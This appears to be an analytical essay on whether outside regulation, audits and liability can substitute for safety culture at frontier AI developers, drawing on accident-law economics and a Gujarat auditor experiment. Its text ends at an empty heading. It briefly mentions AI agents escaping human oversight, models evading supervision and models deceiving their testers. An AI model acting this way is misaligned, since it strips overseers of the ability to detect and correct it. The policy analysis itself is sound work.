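# Can external regulation and independent evaluators replace safety culture inside AI developers?

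## The argument and its terms

Frontier AI developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. Almost everyone who fears what these systems might do wants the developers to be careful, but there are two ideas about where that care should come from. One is that it should come from staff who notice a danger and act on it without being made to. The other is outside control, in which outsiders impose care through rules, licences, inspections, fines, lawsuits and independent evaluators, which are bodies outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. People who trust outside control often argue that firms in aviation, medicines and finance became safe mainly because outsiders forced them to, rather than out of virtue.

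### What Yudkowsky asked for

A blunt statement of the inside view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early voice warning of catastrophe from AI, wrote the text in November 2017. A researcher had asked him what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) would look like. He named six qualities:

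- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control over the project, and over any AGI it runs, deserve that control.
- Research closure: the project can keep its discoveries within a trusted group instead of releasing them by default.
- Strong operational security: outsiders, foreign intelligence agencies included, cannot steal the code.
- Common good commitment: leaders and staff have a credible commitment to the welfare of people now and to the long-term future.
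- Alignment mindset: everyone expects that aligning an AGI, which means getting it to pursue the right ends, will be terribly hard, and someone able to invent deep new safeguards has the power to insist on them.
- Requisite resources: the project has the computing power, talent and private insight to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious rivals.

Yudkowsky graded performance on each, starting from "token". Token security keeps strangers from wandering through the building. Adequate security requires guards, staff screening like that for government clearances, and a server room disconnected from outside networks. Almost nine years ago, he thought that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had left "the basement" on alignment mindset.

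Regulation could secure some of the six requirements more easily than others. A government could write the security standard into law and inspect for compliance. Having enough resources does not depend on how careful a developer is. Alignment mindset would be hard to regulate. Yudkowsky argued that people with only ordinary caution cannot recognise the next level of depth, and that the innocent cannot tell useful paranoia from executives' empty statements about safety. If he is right, inspectors would have as much trouble judging it as investors do. He also thought that trying to arrange even a friendly government's protection would probably make matters worse.

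### The reply in four premises

The natural reply is that society does not wait for this sort of virtue elsewhere. Passengers board aircraft knowing nothing about the airline's management. Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

1. Other hazardous industries became safe.
2. Outside control was the main cause.
3. Outside control works even where internal care is weak.
4. The conditions that made it work in those industries hold for frontier AI.

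If all four claims are true, governments can supervise AI developers without worrying about their character. No single author appears to defend the whole argument, so this is a reconstruction from claims that different people hold, some of whom would dislike the conclusion.

One part of the argument is that AI developers will not become careful on their own. Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, gives two reasons: leading AI labs face pressure to outpace their competitors whatever the consequences for society, and they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause. After a run of crashes caused by faulty software between 2021 and 2023, IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* similarly predicted that autonomous vehicle companies would cut corners unless governments regulated and the industry set clear standards. These are good reasons to want outside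 control, but they are not evidence that it works on a careless firm.

The political version of the argument is more recent. On 16 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They said that technology companies cannot set their own safety rules, and they asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. One signatory, Malo Bourgon, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so support for Yudkowsky's virtues and support for outside rules can evidently coexist in one organisation. The signatories also relied on insiders more than their main demand suggests. They cited whistleblower accounts as grounds for action and wanted Congress to consider protecting whistleblowers, and both depend on employees who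 care enough to speak up.

Much of the historical material comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, and it has the best safety results. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Tesla, which critics accuse of using customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to commercial success, and that regulation played a "small but helpful role" because the threat of losing a licence kept companies in check.

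Four companies are weak evidence for a causal claim. The comparison also poses a problem for the third premise, because the company with the good safety culture had the good record while all four worked under broadly the same light-touch regulation.

The fourth premise may also depend on how easily people can trace a harm to a product, a condition Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with transport and social media. When a vehicle crashes, people can usually make that connection, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. Market pressure has not been enough to fix those harms, and regulators have been slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Outside control might then work well for one kind of AI harm and badly for another.

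*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers the reply limited support at best. It argues against licensing regimes that would let governments decide which models a company may release. It favours resilience, meaning stronger defences in hospitals, power grids and the screening of synthetic biology orders, which help regardless of who built the model. It does count transparency and auditing as common ground with people who are more alarmed about AI.

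Their opponent in that essay was the journalist Derek Thompson. In his summary of their history, a new technology normally goes through an "early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up. He doubts that AI will follow this pattern, because its dangers can surprise even its developers. He therefore rejects the fourth premise, but he concludes that governments need stronger powers over AI companies, not that they should trust the companies' culture. So even if the analogy with older industries fails, that does not by itself establish the inside view.

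### What safety culture is

An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in a report on the review meeting that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident. People in the industry took it up without agreeing on what it meant, and the group tried to settle its meaning in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which makes nuclear safety an overriding priority and gives each issue the attention its significance warrants. In plainer words, safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger when no outsider is checking.

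Australia's civil aviation regulator, CASA, describes organisational culture as "the way we do things around here" and says that every organisation has a safety culture, though some are better than others (*Safety culture*, 2021). An AI developer therefore always has a safety culture, though it may be a bad one.

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, wrote in *Achieving a safe culture* that a safe culture is an informed culture, in which the people in charge know where the hazards are. They can know this only if those closest to the work tell them about errors and near misses, so the organisation needs a reporting culture. Staff will keep quiet if honesty gets them punished, so reporting needs a just culture. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) describes a just culture as a collective understanding of where the line lies between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The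 organisation also needs a learning culture, in which it draws the right lessons from what it hears and is willing to change.

Punishment can break the chain. The nuclear group warned managers against sanctions that encourage people to conceal errors. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) makes a related point, citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wants organisations to invest in learning instead of spending the money on legal protection and limiting their liability. Fines and lawsuits are among the main tools of outside control, and a regulator who uses them clumsily may deter some carelessness but also stop people from reporting the rest.

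Good intentions differ from safety culture, because people can sincerely wish nobody harm and still have no habit of stopping when a result looks odd. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about commanders who nod along vaguely or publish a mission statement about moral humility.

Safety culture also requires more than a written policy. The IAEA group treated a clear policy statement as the first sign of commitment from the top, but held that good practices are not sufficient if staff apply them mechanically. It expected every organisation to respond to its advice with "But this is what we do already", so it proposed questions that are harder to answer with a document. These include whether staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens.

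A safety department does not by itself give an organisation a safety culture either. The group wanted large organisations to have an independent internal unit to scrutinise safety, but it counted that unit as part of the framework that management must provide. It treated the attitude of staff at all levels as a separate component, without which the framework achieves little.

A company with an inadequate safety culture may have safeguards but not make sure that they work. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. Uber had put a test driver in the car to take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. Dobbe recounts that the US National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and failing to deal with the complacency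 that automation causes. The investigators traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture.

### The tools of outside control

Under licensing, nobody may carry on an activity without a government's permission, which the government can withdraw. In an inspection, officials use legal powers to enter a firm and examine what it is doing. In an audit, an independent party checks the firm's records or practices against a standard. In model evaluation, which is specific to AI, testers give a system tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it will help someone make a weapon or try to evade supervision. Under liability, a court makes the firm pay for harm it has caused. This affects the firm's conduct beforehand only if the firm expects victims to trace the harm, sue and win.

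Most of these tools need something from the firm, such as documents, access or candour. Dobbe notes that people may change their behaviour when they know an audit is coming, and that an auditor who is not independent may not be objective. His remedy is a conducive organisational culture. An advocate of the third premise cannot use that remedy, because the premise concerns firms without such a culture.

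### Three meanings of "replace"

Outside control fully replaces safety culture if risk stays acceptable even when the firm's safety culture is poor. Suppose a restaurant cook does not care whether diners get food poisoning. The city receives fridge temperatures from sealed thermometers, sends inspectors unannounced, and shuts the kitchen after a bad reading. If the diners still stay well, outside control has replaced the cook's concern for safety.

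Replacement is partial if outside checks reduce the need for the cook's conscience but don't remove it. For example, thermometers may let the city monitor the fridge, but if no inspector sees whether the cook washes his hands late at night, the city still depends on his conscience for that.

Or suppose the city makes the owner display a hygiene grade on the door. She worries about losing customers, so she trains the staff and promotes the ones who speak up. After a year or two, the cook throws out chicken that might be spoiled without being told to. This is culture-producing regulation, which works by making firms build the care that inspectors cannot supply.

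A fall in food poisoning after the city starts inspecting is compatible with all three premises. Telling them apart requires finding the kitchens where the cook still does not care and seeing what happens there. Similarly, a fall in an industry's accidents after regulation may support the first two premises, but it does not test the third unless we also know what the safety culture inside the firms was like.

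Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, observed that airlines across the world fly much the same aircraft, with crews, controllers and engineers trained and qualified to very similar standards. Yet a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 still varied among them. He offered this as a reason to take safety culture seriously, and it counts against the view that outside control can fully replace it. But states with similar licensing requirements on paper may differ a good deal in how strictly they enforce them, so differences in outside control could explain part of the variation.

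Few people who write about safety want external oversight to replace safety culture entirely. The IAEA group placed legislation at the top of its scheme, as the level that sets the national basis for safety culture. It wanted regulators to have enough staff, money and power, but told them that the primary responsibility for safety rests with the operator. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends safety regulation, legal liability and external audits alongside better organisational cultures. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) also pairs tight regulation with a culture of learning.

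### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, rejects the third premise. He argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking when people don't care about safety, and that companies that don't care will avoid regulation or make it useless. His examples are fraudulent companies that went through audits and car makers that cheated on emissions tests. When people do care, audits, standards and risk analysis can help them achieve their goals. On this view, outside control makes a company's own concern for safety more effective, but does nothing if the company has none.

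The examples show only that a determined firm can defeat some audits and tests for a while, which is less than the thesis claims. It is an empirical question whether such a firm can also defeat a well-designed audit or test, with surprise visits and an inspector who does not depend on the firm for her pay.

Manheim is not hopeful about culture either. People in AI disagree about what the risks are. Most of the harms are rare, lie in the future or fall on others, so staff do not learn caution from daily work as they can where they live with the danger. Checklists and drills suit present hazards better than unfamiliar ones. The field took its habits from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed. If he is right about both culture and outside control, outsiders cannot fix careless developers, which are also the least likely to fix themselves.

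He accepts that audits can help in one way even if nobody at the firm cares about safety, by making a lack of safety common knowledge. The customers, investors and legislators who read the results must then care about it.

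## What economic and legal theory predicts

Manheim doubts that outsiders can control a company that does not care about safety. Economists who study accident law usually model such a company, one that pays for a precaution only if it expects to save more than the cost in damages or fines. They ask what mix of courts and rules would make it behave well anyway. Their work bears on the third premise, that outside control works even where internal care is weak.

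### Courts or rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation that tells firms in advance what precautions to take. He named four factors that decide which works better: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay in full for the harm, whether the firm would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

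When a firm knows more than the regulator about the harm it could cause, that favours liability over regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the formal argument. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) that it causes a harm of size h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that has assets y and expects to be sued with probability q if it causes harm instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the two sums are identical, and the firm takes the right amount of care without a regulator. A regulator who cannot see each firm's h has to set one standard for the average case, so firms that pose little danger spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little.

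An AI developer knows how it trained a model and what odd behaviour its staff saw in testing. An official learns this only if the developer discloses it or gives her access, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But Shavell thought that regulators might know more when a risk takes specialist knowledge to assess, as with many threats to health and the environment. A government's biologists, for example, may understand better than a software company what a terrorist could do with a model's help. If the company underestimates the danger, it will take too little care even when it expects to pay for every accident. And if AI's dangers surprise even developers, as Thompson fears, then neither developers nor regulators have the knowledge that this comparison assumes.

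Shavell also treats the firm as a single decision-maker that knows its own risks. Managers know those risks only if staff report what they see, which was Reason's point about an informed culture. If engineers keep quiet, the company loses much of the knowledge that made liability attractive. Part of the economic case for liability therefore depends on a decent safety culture, although economists do not put it that way.

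The firm's limited ability to pay is a more serious problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment as though it were a $30,000 one. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can never lose more than it has. A large AI developer could probably pay for most ordinary harms, such as faulty code or bad medical advice, but not for an engineered pandemic, which is closer to what people who fear frontier AI have in mind. The developer may also have less to pay with after a disaster, because much of a young technology company's value lies in its expected sales, and a disaster caused by its own product would damage those.

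Insurance is only a partial remedy. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would not otherwise bear, so he has little reason to buy it. Where firms do insure, the insurer can act as another outside control by charging less to firms that take precautions, but only if it can observe those precautions. Shavell thought an insurer could cheaply verify that a firm had installed a safety device, but might be unable to tell how well a nuclear utility trained its operators. In that case, cover would weaken the utility's motive to train them. Insurers would have the same difficulty observing much of safety culture.

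Shavell gave three reasons why many injured people never sue: they may be unable to trace the harm to its source, the harm may appear only years later, or it may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. All three could apply to AI. If criminals use several models to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn which models helped, let alone prove that one developer's carelessness made the difference. A crash involving a self-driving car is easier to trace, so the threat of a lawsuit should deter carelessness better in that case.

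Liability can have lower administrative costs than regulation, but the saving seems small for frontier AI. Shavell (2012) showed in a stylised model that negligence law is cheaper to enforce because courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm has occurred, while regulators must check compliance whether or not it does. Lawsuits are expensive once they start, however. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, reported estimates that administration costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Frontier AI has only a few developers to supervise, and the money saved by waiting for the first accident is not worth the risk if that accident could be a catastrophe.

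### Using both

In the 1983 paper, Shavell compared liability and regulation, alone and in combination, for firms that could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. When firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, liability alone did better than regulation alone. The best policy combined liability with a low minimum standard, which affected only the least dangerous firms because liability already gave the others reason to do more. When assets fell to $60,000 and the chance of suit to 50%, regulation alone did better than liability alone. Adding liability to the standard then achieved nothing, because no firm stood to lose enough in court to do more than the standard required.

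The catastrophic risks of frontier AI look more like the second case. If so, the theory favours regulating them, but it also predicts that an indifferent developer will do only what the rules require. Preventing dangers that the rule-makers did not foresee then depends on the conscience of the developer's staff. Liability could cover some of these dangers where the harms are smaller and victims can trace them.

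Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that fear of litigation may hold back useful work when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does. In such cases, they say, meeting standards set in advance should reduce a firm's liability, and in some situations remove it. AI developers could fairly say that society gains more from their innovations than they do. But a company that has met the standard and cannot be sued has no financial reason to act when an engineer later finds a new problem.

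The theory describes history reasonably well. Shavell suggested that societies leave everyday accidents mostly to the courts and regulate activities whose harms are large or hard to trace, much as the four factors would recommend. He warned against reading too much into the fit, since interest groups also shape regulation. The pattern may explain why hazardous industries acquired regulators, but it doesn't show whether the regulators made them safe.

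### A precaution that does not pay

Suppose an extra round of testing would cost a developer $50 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth doing because it reduces the expected harm by $100 million (1% of $10 billion). But suppose the developer could pay at most $3 billion. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm it causes however careful it was, testing would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $30 million (1% of $3 billion). That is $20 million less than the tests cost, so the developer skips them. It would break even only if courts could reach at least $5 billion of its assets.

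Under a negligence rule, the developer would have reason to run the tests. It pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, so spending $50 million on the tests would free it from the whole expected bill of $60 million (2% of $3 billion). Shavell showed in general that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence for this reason. But the developer would still skip the tests if victims had less than a five-in-six chance of suing and winning. The court also has to know how much testing was enough, and experts may disagree about that for a new kind of system.

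Negligence law also gives a developer that has run the tests no financial reason to train fewer dangerous models, because the developer isn't liable for the 1% chance of disaster that remains. Shavell noted that the same problem affects any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development.

Now let a regulator fine the developer $600 million for skipping the tests, whether or not any harm follows. If the fine is the only threat, the developer compares $50 million with $600 million times the chance that the regulator catches it. It runs the tests only if that chance exceeds 8.3%. If strict liability applies as well, the lawsuit threat already supplies $30 million of the incentive, and the fine has to supply only the missing $20 million. A detection rate above 3.3% is then enough. (The figure rises to about 3.4% if the fine comes out of the same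 $3 billion that victims would claim.)

A larger fine would make up for rarer inspections, but only to a point. This developer could pay at most $3 billion, and a fine of that size would still need a detection rate of about 1.7% to work on its own. Below that rate, raising the statutory fine has no effect. Higher damages fail for the same reason. Economists often recommend them when some wrongdoers escape suit, so that a firm with a one-in-two chance of paying would owe double, but this developer's damages would already exceed its assets. The other responses Shavell listed include minimum asset requirements and criminal liability, and the threat of prison does not depend on the company's assets.

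All these numbers are invented. Nobody can say with much confidence that a given test halves the chance of an AI disaster, so a real regulator could not set a fine this precisely. An inspector could also tell if the precaution in this example were missing, but would find much less evidence of an engineer's decision not to look into a strange result.

### What happens to the work nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a job that an employer can measure only in part. The worker divides a limited amount of attention among several tasks. The employer sees imperfect signals of the results and can pay a fixed wage, a reward for each measured result, or a mixture. A bigger reward for one task makes the worker give it more attention, some of it taken from the other tasks. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the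 measurable one should be. Sometimes the employer does best by paying only a fixed wage, even when some of the work can be measured well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

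A regulator could put an AI developer in the teacher's position. Suppose a safety team spends 60 hours a week running standard tests and 40 investigating unexplained results. The government then starts fining companies that submit their standard tests late. Managers who care only about the fine move the team to 90 hours on the tests and 10 on the investigations. The company's compliance record improves, and the regulator may conclude that the company has become safer, even though its managers have cut the work that was more likely to reveal the next unexpected problem.

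Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that tasks compete for attention, which is not always true of safety work. An engineer running a required test may notice something odd she would otherwise have missed, and the requirement then increases unmeasured work too. Whether required tests increase or reduce unmeasured work overall probably depends on how mechanical the tests are and whether the engineer has time to follow up.

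Their analysis also suggests a way for regulators to encourage work they cannot measure. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it directly or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe restrictions that reduce competing rewards as substitutes for performance pay, useful where performance is hard to assess. In an AI company, careful investigation competes mainly with the race to release. If the law made every developer wait two months between finishing a model and selling it, a team that spent those weeks on an unexplained result would cost its employer much less in lost sales. An inspector would only have to check the dates. An indifferent company could still waste the two months, so the rule would reduce the sales lost to careful work but would not guarantee that the work was done.

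They also found that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A developer could do this by giving the required tests to one team and open-ended investigation to a second team on fixed pay. The split is harder to make for the engineers who build the models, since noticing that something has gone wrong is part of their work.

### What a regulator can prescribe

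If a regulator knows which precaution works and the firms are similar enough to use it, the regulator can require that precaution. Food inspectors, for example, can demand a fridge. If the regulator does not know the best method but can measure the result, it can set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it, as when a government caps what a factory may discharge into a river. Neither approach works well where firms differ and the result is hard to measure before something goes wrong, but the regulator can still require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow that plan.

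In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this last approach and set out a framework for when to choose it over the other two, which they call technology-based and performance-based regulation. Their case studies came from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. An earlier working paper (Coglianese and Lazer 2001) explained that management-based regulation moves discretion from the government to the firm. The firm decides how to build public goals into its management, while officials provide general guidelines for judging the outcome.

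Frontier AI seems to belong mostly in this third group. Governments can prescribe some technology, such as particular protections against model theft. They can also set performance limits where a test exists, for example on how often a model gives detailed help with a nerve agent. But regulators have no proven technology to require, and no reliable way to measure success, when the danger is that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. They can only require the developer to explain how it manages that danger and check whether the explanation is sound.

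This is also the clearest attempt in the theory at regulation that produces culture. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it. Officials look at how a firm makes decisions, whereas the older approach treated the firm as a black box that responds to the threat of penalties.

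The drawback is that officials must now judge management, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that what counts as "good management" is ambiguous. They also found that regulators must intervene at several stages of production, which involves them in firms' operations far more than other kinds of regulation do. An indifferent company can exploit the ambiguity by writing a good plan and ignoring it. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese urges caution because such strategies do not always change firms' behavior by much. Regulators rely on management plans when they cannot specify or measure safety, which is also when hollow plans are hardest to expose. This counts against the third premise for the least understood AI risks.

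### How checks combine

People often respond to worries about any single safeguard by proposing several. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If a developer's staff miss some share of the faults in its models, and an outside evaluator misses some share of those, the proportion of faults that both miss is the product of the two shares.

| Faults that insiders miss | Share of those that the outsider also misses | Faults that get through |
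|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% |

If careful insiders and an independent outside evaluator each miss 10% of faults, one fault in a hundred survives both checks. If the insiders become careless and miss 90%, nine in a hundred survive. That is nine times as many, but far fewer than the 90 that would survive without the evaluator. Manheim's claim that outside checks do nothing for a company that does not care is therefore too strong when the evaluator does her own work.

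It is nearly right for the last row, where the evaluator relies on the developer's records and so tends to overlook what the staff overlooked. She misses 80% of the faults they missed. When insiders are careless, her review lowers the share of surviving faults only from 90% to 72%. Even when insiders are careful, 8% of faults survive because she depends on their records, almost as many as when insiders are careless but the evaluator is independent. Giving the evaluator her own access to the model can therefore matter as much as improving the developer's staff.

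To replace the careful insiders completely, the outside evaluator would have to bring the share of faults that survive back down to 1% on her own. She could then miss only about one in ninety of the faults that careless staff left behind, compared with one in ten before. It would be easier to add a second independent evaluator who also missed 10%, which would leave 0.9% of faults (90% × 10% × 10%). This is an argument for full replacement, but it holds only if the two evaluators have different blind spots. Two firms that run the same tests will mostly miss the same faults, and neither will find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

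The percentages also understate the difference between the two developers, because the careless one probably creates more faults to begin with. If it creates 300 and the careful one creates 100, a 9% survival rate leaves the careless developer with 27 faults, compared with one for the careful developer. Finding a fault also does no good unless somebody fixes it.

### Five conditions for full replacement

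Five conditions would have to hold for outside control to keep the risk acceptable at a developer where everyone does only what is profitable for the company.

1. **Observable danger.** Outsiders can see the hazard, or the missing precaution, without depending on the company's honesty. If the chance of detection is close to zero, no fine deters.
2. **An agreed standard.** Inspectors and courts can tell enough care from too little. Without that, negligence has no meaning and a hollow management plan passes.
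3. **Time to act.** Enough time passes between the first visible sign and the harm for someone to step in. Otherwise inspection only records what happened.
4. **A credible penalty.** The company expects to lose more by neglecting the danger than by dealing with it, which requires both assets to lose and a government willing to take them.
5. **Recoverable harm.** Society can survive the failures that get through, repair the damage and tighten the rules. Even the best row of the table lets 1% through.

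At the restaurant with the indifferent cook, a warm fridge meets all five conditions. A sealed thermometer shows the temperature, food scientists know what it should be, an inspector can often arrive before anyone eats the chicken, the city can close the kitchen, and most people recover from food poisoning. The cook's unwashed hands do not meet the first condition.

A company can therefore meet the conditions for one hazard and not for another. If an AI developer leaks its customers' conversations, investigators can establish what happened, the standards are fairly settled, and money can partly repair the damage. External oversight could conceivably replace safety culture entirely for that hazard. If a model might deceive its testers, outsiders could struggle to detect the danger at all, and they have no agreed threshold for intervening.

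The conditions can sometimes substitute for one another. A high penalty makes up for infrequent inspection, but only up to what the firm can pay. Licensing can give the government time to act, because the developer has to wait for permission to release. The fifth condition is harder to replace. Aircraft investigators can study a wreck and change the rules for the next flight, but if a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall the copies.

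## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors

Theory can predict when an indifferent firm should respond to inspectors and auditors, but not by how much. To measure the size of the response, researchers need to compare firms that differ only in how closely outsiders watch them. Assigning extra scrutiny by lottery makes this comparison possible.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tried to make up for weak government inspections by requiring the more polluting factories to undergo environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

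Under the scheme's rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. But plants chose their own auditors, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed up on them.

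Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in collaboration with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

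- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
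- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

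### False reports and real pollution

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were largely false. The legal limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of plants below it, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges' back-checks found only 19% of plants in that narrow band and 59% over the limit. If plants had cleaned up just enough to stay legal, the back-checks would have shown the same pattern as the auditors' reports.

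Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, but some continued, since auditors still reported too many plants as just below the particle limit.

Plants under the new rules then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, compared with an average reading of 191 and a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine, because the same plants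 had long records of violations.

Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an accurate report put them at much greater risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 50% over the limit. The improvement was clearer for water pollution than for air pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose less than three percentage points from 57%, which could be chance.

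This is good evidence for a modest version of the third premise. Many of these plants had been relying on false reports, and nobody tried to change their managers' values, yet the worst polluters cut their pollution once the regulator was likely to learn the truth. But about 40% of readings were still over the legal limit after two years of better audits. A manager who cared about the river might have kept cutting pollution after the threat of closure passed. Better auditing in Gujarat reduced the harm that indifferent managers did, but it fell well short of fully replacing a safety culture.

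The researchers also did not measure how much the managers cared about pollution. Some plants may have polluted because filters and treatment tanks are expensive, and some managers may have started to take pollution more seriously once they saw honest figures. The improvement was concentrated where penalties were harshest, which looks more like fear of closure than a change in attitude, but the trial was not designed to distinguish between the two.

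The result also depended on a regulator that was willing to punish. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants that took part in the audits had lost their water or electricity at least once for violations. If the regulator had filed the reports and done nothing, more truthful auditors would have given the plants little reason to spend money on treatment.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

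The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement was not just a result of the new system attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. Their professional standards were not enough to keep their reports truthful when the plant they were judging hired them.

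The trial does not show which of the four changes caused the results. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not test each change separately, and they doubted that some of them would work alone. A plant can still bribe an auditor who is paid from a central fund if nobody checks her readings. If the colleges check her readings but plants still choose their auditors, she still has reason to build a reputation for leniency. So the trial provides no direct evidence for a reform that changes only who pays the auditor.

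Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint at which parts of the new rules mattered. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, with no similar jump under the old rules. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants that still chose and paid them. This second result suggests that surprise back-checks may help even in industries where the audited firms would resist losing control of the payment.

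Financial auditors and credit rating agencies normally work for the firms they judge, and in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. The same issue arises with AI developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The researchers estimated that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively valued its benefits at $7,300. But the trial lasted only two years, and they warned that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors if the reform became permanent. Each year, about 30% of plants under the new rules submitted no audit report, despite the legal penalties. The researchers also suspected that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were among those that didn't submit one. When firms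 can skip audits without much risk, the audits will tend to miss the firms that most need them.

### Extra inspections that achieved little

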